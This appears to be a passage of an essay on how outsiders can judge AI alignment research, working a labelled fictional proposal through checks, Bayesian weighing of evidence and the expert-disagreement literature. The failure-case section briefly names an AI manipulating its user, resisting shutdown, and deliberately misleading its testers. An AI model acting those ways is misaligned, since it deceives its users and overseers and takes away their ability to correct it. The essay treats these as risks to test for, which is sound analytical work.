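When the founders announced the journal, one commenter argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical, and asked whether the journal would take very speculative philosophy, including work that wasn't yet clear even to its author. Riedel replied that the journal could review a subject well only if it had a good editor for it. He also thought that publishing work with less objective standards was risky for a new journal in a technical field, since even a slight reputation for softness could hurt it early on. But he agreed that there was no point in a journal that excluded the work that mattered, and suggested that somebody compile a list of exemplary philosophy papers.

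The rules that followed are a compromise. The journal welcomes moral philosophy and arguments without mathematics, but the arguments have to be precise. This requirement is reasonable for a journal, because reviewers can say little about whether an argument is correct when its meaning is unsettled. But the rules don't improve the situation for early, exploratory work.

Another commenter questioned the journal's name, arguing that alignment means giving an AI human values, whereas the journal's real subject is theoretical AI safety. The commenter's own research was on which AI systems might be safe, whatever their values, because they don't pursue their goals without restraint. The founders don't seem to have answered this comment directly. In the announcement, they had already called "AI alignment" a broad and contested label and let the editorial board change the journal's scope over time.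 The current scope covers "understanding, predicting, and steering" AI systems in general, so research like the commenter's would probably qualify despite the name.

To deter junk submissions, one reader proposed that authors put down a deposit, which they would lose if reviewers rejected the paper as worthless. After someone replied that this might alarm universities, the reader suggested asking only independent researchers for the money. Riedel pointed to *Quantum*, a physics journal that charges about $700 but waives the fee for almost anyone who asks. As far as he knew, poor submissions had not overwhelmed it, and rejections by its editors seemed to be enough to control them. The Alignment Journal's published rules don't include a deposit.

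## The six questions applied to an invented proposal

The proposal in this section is fictional. Suppose that an engineer with no institution posts a paper online about a quantity A(t), the agreement between an AI's values and a human's at time t. It runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. The main theorem is that if

$$\frac{dA}{dt}\ge k(1-A)$$

for some positive constant k, then A approaches 1. In words, if agreement always grows at least as fast as a fixed fraction of the remaining disagreement, the disagreement dies away.

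To prove this, write D for the disagreement, 1 − A. It shrinks as fast as A grows, so the assumption becomes dD/dt ≤ −kD. By the product rule,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{kt}D\right)=e^{kt}\left(\frac{dD}{dt}+kD\right)\le 0.$$

So $e^{kt}D$ never rises above its starting value, D(0), and dividing by $e^{kt}$ gives

$$1-A(t)\le (1-A(0))\,e^{-kt}.$$

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero and A can't exceed 1, so A approaches 1. In the engineer's example, A starts at 0.5 and k is 0.1 per day. After 30 days the disagreement is at most $0.5e^{-3}$, or about 0.025, so A is at least 0.975. The engineer concludes that a month of training is enough to align an AI almost perfectly.

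### Cheap checks first

Anyone who knows calculus can confirm in ten minutes that the proof is valid, which answers question 2. Most proofs take much longer to check, as the flawed proof about natural latents did.

It usually makes sense to do the quicker checks first, because a proposal that fails one may never need the longer ones. If a reader has 100 proposals, each with a proof that takes 10 hours to check, checking every proof would take 1,000 hours. If the reader first spends 20 minutes on each proposal and finds that 80 are too vague to assess, the total falls to about 233 hours. The times below are rough guesses for a short paper.

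| Check | Question | Time | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out one example | 1 | 20 minutes | Anyone who can follow the definitions |
| Ask what result would count against the claim | 5 | 20 minutes | Anyone |
| Find out who has tried to break it, and how the author replied | 6 | 1 hour | Anyone, with help on technical replies |
| Put the main assumption into plain words and compare it with the conclusion | 3 | 2 hours | Anyone who can read the formula |
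| Decide whether real systems meet the assumption | 3 | Days | An AI researcher |
| Try the known failure cases | 4 | Days | An alignment researcher |
| Check the proof | 2 | Minutes to months | A mathematician, or a proof checker if someone writes the proof in its language |
| Run an experiment | 5 | Weeks | A machine-learning engineer |

Quick checks can also lead readers to reject good work. Readers who stopped at the abstract of Koen Holtman's 2019 paper missed proofs in which nobody has reported a wrong step. When a proposal fails an early check, it is worth sending the author one specific question before giving up on it.

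### What a non-specialist can find

Suppose the AI and its user, Maria, agree on nine choices about lunch and disagree on a tenth, about whether to lie to a doctor. A reader who counts choices gets A = 0.9, but one who gives the lie as much weight as all the lunches together gets 0.5. The paper has no procedure for measuring A, so neither reader is wrong, and the engineer's 0.975 could describe very different levels of agreement.

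The proposal also fails when the reader asks what would count against it. Suppose everyone agrees that some AI has stalled at A = 0.8. Then dA/dt is zero, which is less than 0.2k, so this AI doesn't meet the theorem's assumption. The engineer can truthfully reply that the theorem doesn't apply to this AI or to any other that stalls, so no experiment can count against the proposal.

The main fault is also in the assumption, which requires agreement to keep growing at some minimum rate whenever it is incomplete. Getting an AI to do that is the alignment problem itself. The assumption is even harder to meet than the conclusion, because an AI whose agreement pauses for a day at 0.7 and later climbs to 1 satisfies the conclusion but breaks the assumption.

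The engineer could object that the assumptions of any valid theorem in a sense contain its conclusion. But theorems differ in how much they assume and in whether anything has been shown to meet their conditions. The logical induction paper sets a very demanding criterion and then proves that a computer program can meet it, while the engineer only sets a criterion. A milder assumption, that agreement always grows, would be easier to believe but too weak to prove the engineer's conclusion. If $A(t)=0.8-0.3e^{-t}$, agreement starts at 0.5 and grows forever without reaching 0.8. The engineer rules this out only by assuming the rate k(1 − A), and gives no reason to expect that rate from any AI.

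The paper's acknowledgments list two friends and a chatbot, but none of them seems to have tried to find flaws in it, so their approval is very weak evidence that the proposal is sound.

### Failure cases and the limits of proof

An alignment researcher would next try the known failure cases, such as manipulation and resistance to shutdown. Agreement also grows when the human moves towards the AI, so an AI that talked Maria into wanting whatever it wanted would satisfy the theorem. An AI with A = 0.975 might disagree with Maria about little except whether she may switch it off. A non-specialist might think of these cases, but probably wouldn't know which of the obvious remedies have already failed.

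No proof can settle whether A captures what people mean by shared values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), explains this limit by sorting research by how people can evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a measured score improved. In normal science, which for him includes mathematics, they can use experiments or formal methods such as proof. In conceptual research, they mostly have to think and argue. Carlsmith considers humanity's record of judging conceptual research fairly weak, because disagreements in fields like philosophy and futurism are widespread and persistent.

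Whether research is conceptual in this sense depends on how people have to judge it, not on how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Carlsmith does count the logical induction paper, despite its theorems, and ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge. He argues that much of the value of formal alignment work is supposed to come from turning an intuitive idea into mathematics, and formal methods can't check whether the mathematics fits the idea.

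Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating alignment research that people can test by experiment. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more worried, because somebody still has to decide what an experiment implies about a more advanced AI. They accept that people can judge some things reliably without being able to say exactly how, such as whether a picture shows a bus. They worry about tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong, and they think alignment research involves many of these.

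### Repairing the proposal

Suppose the engineer accepts the criticism and starts again. Before training begins, Maria makes several thousand choices, each between two options. Someone else picks 400 of them at random and keeps them from the AI. A is now the share of these 400 choices on which the AI picks the same option as Maria, so an AI that guesses at random starts at about 0.5. The engineer names the model and the training method, fixes k at 0.1 per day, and predicts that A will be at least 0.975 after 30 days.

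The new definition of A creates a problem because people are inconsistent. Maria might change her answer one time in ten when she sees a question again. Even an AI that always predicted her likelier answer would then match her no more than about 95 per cent of the time, so A couldn't reach 0.975. The engineer has to narrow the claim to choices on which Maria gives the same answer twice. Nobody could have found this problem in the original paper, because its definition of A was too vague to conflict with anything.

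The prediction must also differ from that of a simpler account, in which the AI learns only what most people would choose. Suppose Maria sides with the majority on 320 of the 400 choices and against it on 80. On the simpler account, A will level off at about 0.8. The engineer's prediction allows at most 10 mistakes, so the AI would have to match at least 70 of Maria's 80 unusual choices. A test made up of typical choices couldn't distinguish the two accounts, because both predict a high score on it.

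Before the test, the engineer announces that fewer than 380 matches out of 400 will refute the claim. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97.5 per cent would score that badly by chance less than once in 500 tests. Fixing k in advance is just as important, because otherwise the engineer could look at a result of 0.8 and decide that k had been 0.03 all along.

The proposal now has satisfactory answers to questions 1 and 5. It also has a partial answer to question 4, because the AI can't raise its score by changing Maria's mind after she has recorded her choices. The theorem hardly matters any more, because the interesting claim is that this training method closes the gap at this rate, and only the experiment can support that.

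If the experiment succeeds, it will show that an AI can predict Maria's answers to written questions, which is only a proxy for how the AI would behave with real power. Research with far more resources has the same limitation. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten alignment failures that existing tests can measure. It includes the caveats that these tests are only proxies for misbehaviour in actual use, and that nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens.

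Carlsmith answers a similar worry by arguing that evidence about ordinary behaviour can support predictions about untested situations. For example, before he hands Bob a knife, he can be confident that Bob won't stab him. This is a good reply as long as Bob hasn't been putting on an act. Carlsmith agrees that an AI that deliberately misled its testers would be a serious problem, and the engineer's experiment couldn't detect such an AI.

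### Adding up the evidence

Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 is sound, meaning that it would work on the systems it is meant for. The odds that a given proposal is sound are then 1 to 999. Each test has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a sound proposal is to pass than an unsound one. When a proposal passes a test, the reader multiplies the odds by that ratio. All the numbers here are invented.

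| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| Strangers can work out examples | 5 | 5 to 999 | 0.5% |
| A prediction recorded in advance comes true | 10 | 50 to 999 | 4.8% |
| A specialist tries hard to break it and fails | 10 | 500 to 999 | 33% |

In an imagined pool of 10,000 proposals, 10 are sound and pass every test. Of the 9,990 unsound ones, a fifth pass the first test, a tenth of those pass the second, and a tenth of the remainder pass the third, which leaves about 20. About 30 proposals therefore pass all three tests, and 10 of them are sound.

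The answer depends heavily on the starting odds. A reader who began at 1 to 99 would end at about 83 per cent. The calculation shows that none of these passes is enough on its own to make an unlikely proposal likely, but it can't supply the right starting odds.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the tests are independent, so that an unsound proposal that passes one test is no more likely than other unsound proposals to pass the next, and likewise for sound ones. Suppose the specialist hears about the successful prediction and reads the paper less critically. An unsound proposal that got lucky in the experiment will then probably pass the specialist's review too. If this reduces the specialist's ratio from 10 to 2, the final probability is only 9 per cent. If the specialist approves anything with a good experimental result, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 4.8 per cent.

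The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out the same point for experts' opinions. Let X mean that one expert accepts a hypothesis H, and Y that another expert does. Then

$$\frac{P(X,Y\mid H)}{P(X,Y\mid \text{not }H)}=\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\text{not }H)}.$$

The last fraction measures how much evidence the other expert adds. If that expert is just as likely to follow a colleague's opinion when H is false as when it is true, the fraction equals 1 and the agreement adds nothing. Goldman's extreme example is a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes, so that a thousand disciples provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

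Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the general principle that Goldman drew from such cases and gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger group. Followers can add evidence if they chose their leader well, since their choice is a judgement about who is reliable.

Dependence between experts doesn't always weaken the evidence from their agreement. Wright (2024) shows in *The Value of Independence between Experts* that the effect depends on whether dependence makes them more likely to agree on truths or on falsehoods. Suppose two reviewers each approve 90 per cent of sound proposals and 9 per cent of unsound ones. If their verdicts are independent, approval by both has a likelihood ratio of 100. If they always make the same mistakes about unsound proposals but judge sound ones independently, the ratio falls to 9. If they instead always agree about sound proposals and judge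 unsound ones independently, it rises to about 111.

Shared mistakes are easy to make. The experiment and the specialist's review might both depend on the assumption that written choices reveal what someone values, and if that is wrong, passing both checks is worth much less. Bowkis and colleagues warn that an overall safety assessment can be badly wrong for this reason even when every piece of evidence in it is correct. Using different kinds of reviewers helps reduce this risk. Wright compares ten identical experts, each deciding alone, to checking the same evidence ten times. For the engineer's proposal, a mathematician, an experimenter and someone who studies how AI systems deceive their testers would be better than three mathematicians.

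### When the experts disagree

Suppose the experiment succeeds, and one specialist says the AI has learned Maria's values while another says it has only learned to predict her answers. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work directly from evaluating the process that produced it. To judge a string theory textbook, a reader can try to follow the physics or look into the reputations of the professors who wrote it. A non-specialist who can't follow the specialists' arguments has to rely mainly on judging the specialists, which is hard even when both are honest. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that effective altruists had spent ten years unable to decide whether to believe him or Paul Christiano about alignment.

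Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and what others think of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that these are the right things to look at but argues that using them well takes expertise a novice lacks.

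Goldman suggests that a novice has some reason to think one expert knows more than another if the first rebuts every point and the second leaves the rebuttals unanswered. Levy answers that a well-prepared debater can out-argue a real expert. Counting how many experts agree has a similar weakness, because dissenters can attribute any consensus to groupthink, and an outsider can't easily tell whether they are right.

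Interests are sometimes easier to see. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues, who found that 38 per cent of cancer-drug studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. But Levy points out that ordinary scientists also depend on grants and prestige, and a novice can't easily tell whose judgement suffers more. An unaffiliated author may have no sponsor but still have a stake in an idea after spending ten years on it.

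Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be one that anybody can check later. Few people can calculate whether an eclipse will occur over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but everyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Levy objects that success is often harder to see. A driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Alignment theory has few past predictions to check, and the predictions that matter most concern AI systems that don't exist yet.

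Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* describes the worst case. A cognitive island is a field with no test of expertise that outsiders can understand and no link to another field that has one. Particle physics isn't an island, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Morality may well be an island. People on an island must use their own judgement to choose whom to trust, so even well-meaning people with mistaken views will tend to pick experts who reinforce those views.

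Alignment theory is only partly an island, because its proofs connect it to mathematics, and a good counterexample may need only arithmetic. Its claims about superintelligent AI have no such connection. A novice can therefore make progress by looking for the part of a dispute that someone could test. In the engineer's case, the novice could ask both specialists to predict, in writing, how well the AI will match Maria on a kind of choice absent from its training. If one says 95 per cent and the other 80, anyone can see which prediction was closer. Either specialist might later call the test irrelevant, as Levy would expect, but that is harder after agreeing to it in advance.

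Levy himself thinks people mostly use Goldman's criteria to extend trust they already have, for example from a university to its graduates. This does little for an unaffiliated author unless someone the reader already trusts has examined the work and explained what they found. If the specialists can't name a test on which they disagree, and the reader has no more reason to trust one than the other, the reader shouldn't pick a side. Suppose one specialist gives the proposal a 60 per cent chance of being sound and the other gives it 4 per cent. The reader could reasonably settle on the average, 32 per cent, which is too low to justify switching on a powerful AI but high enough to justify paying for another test.
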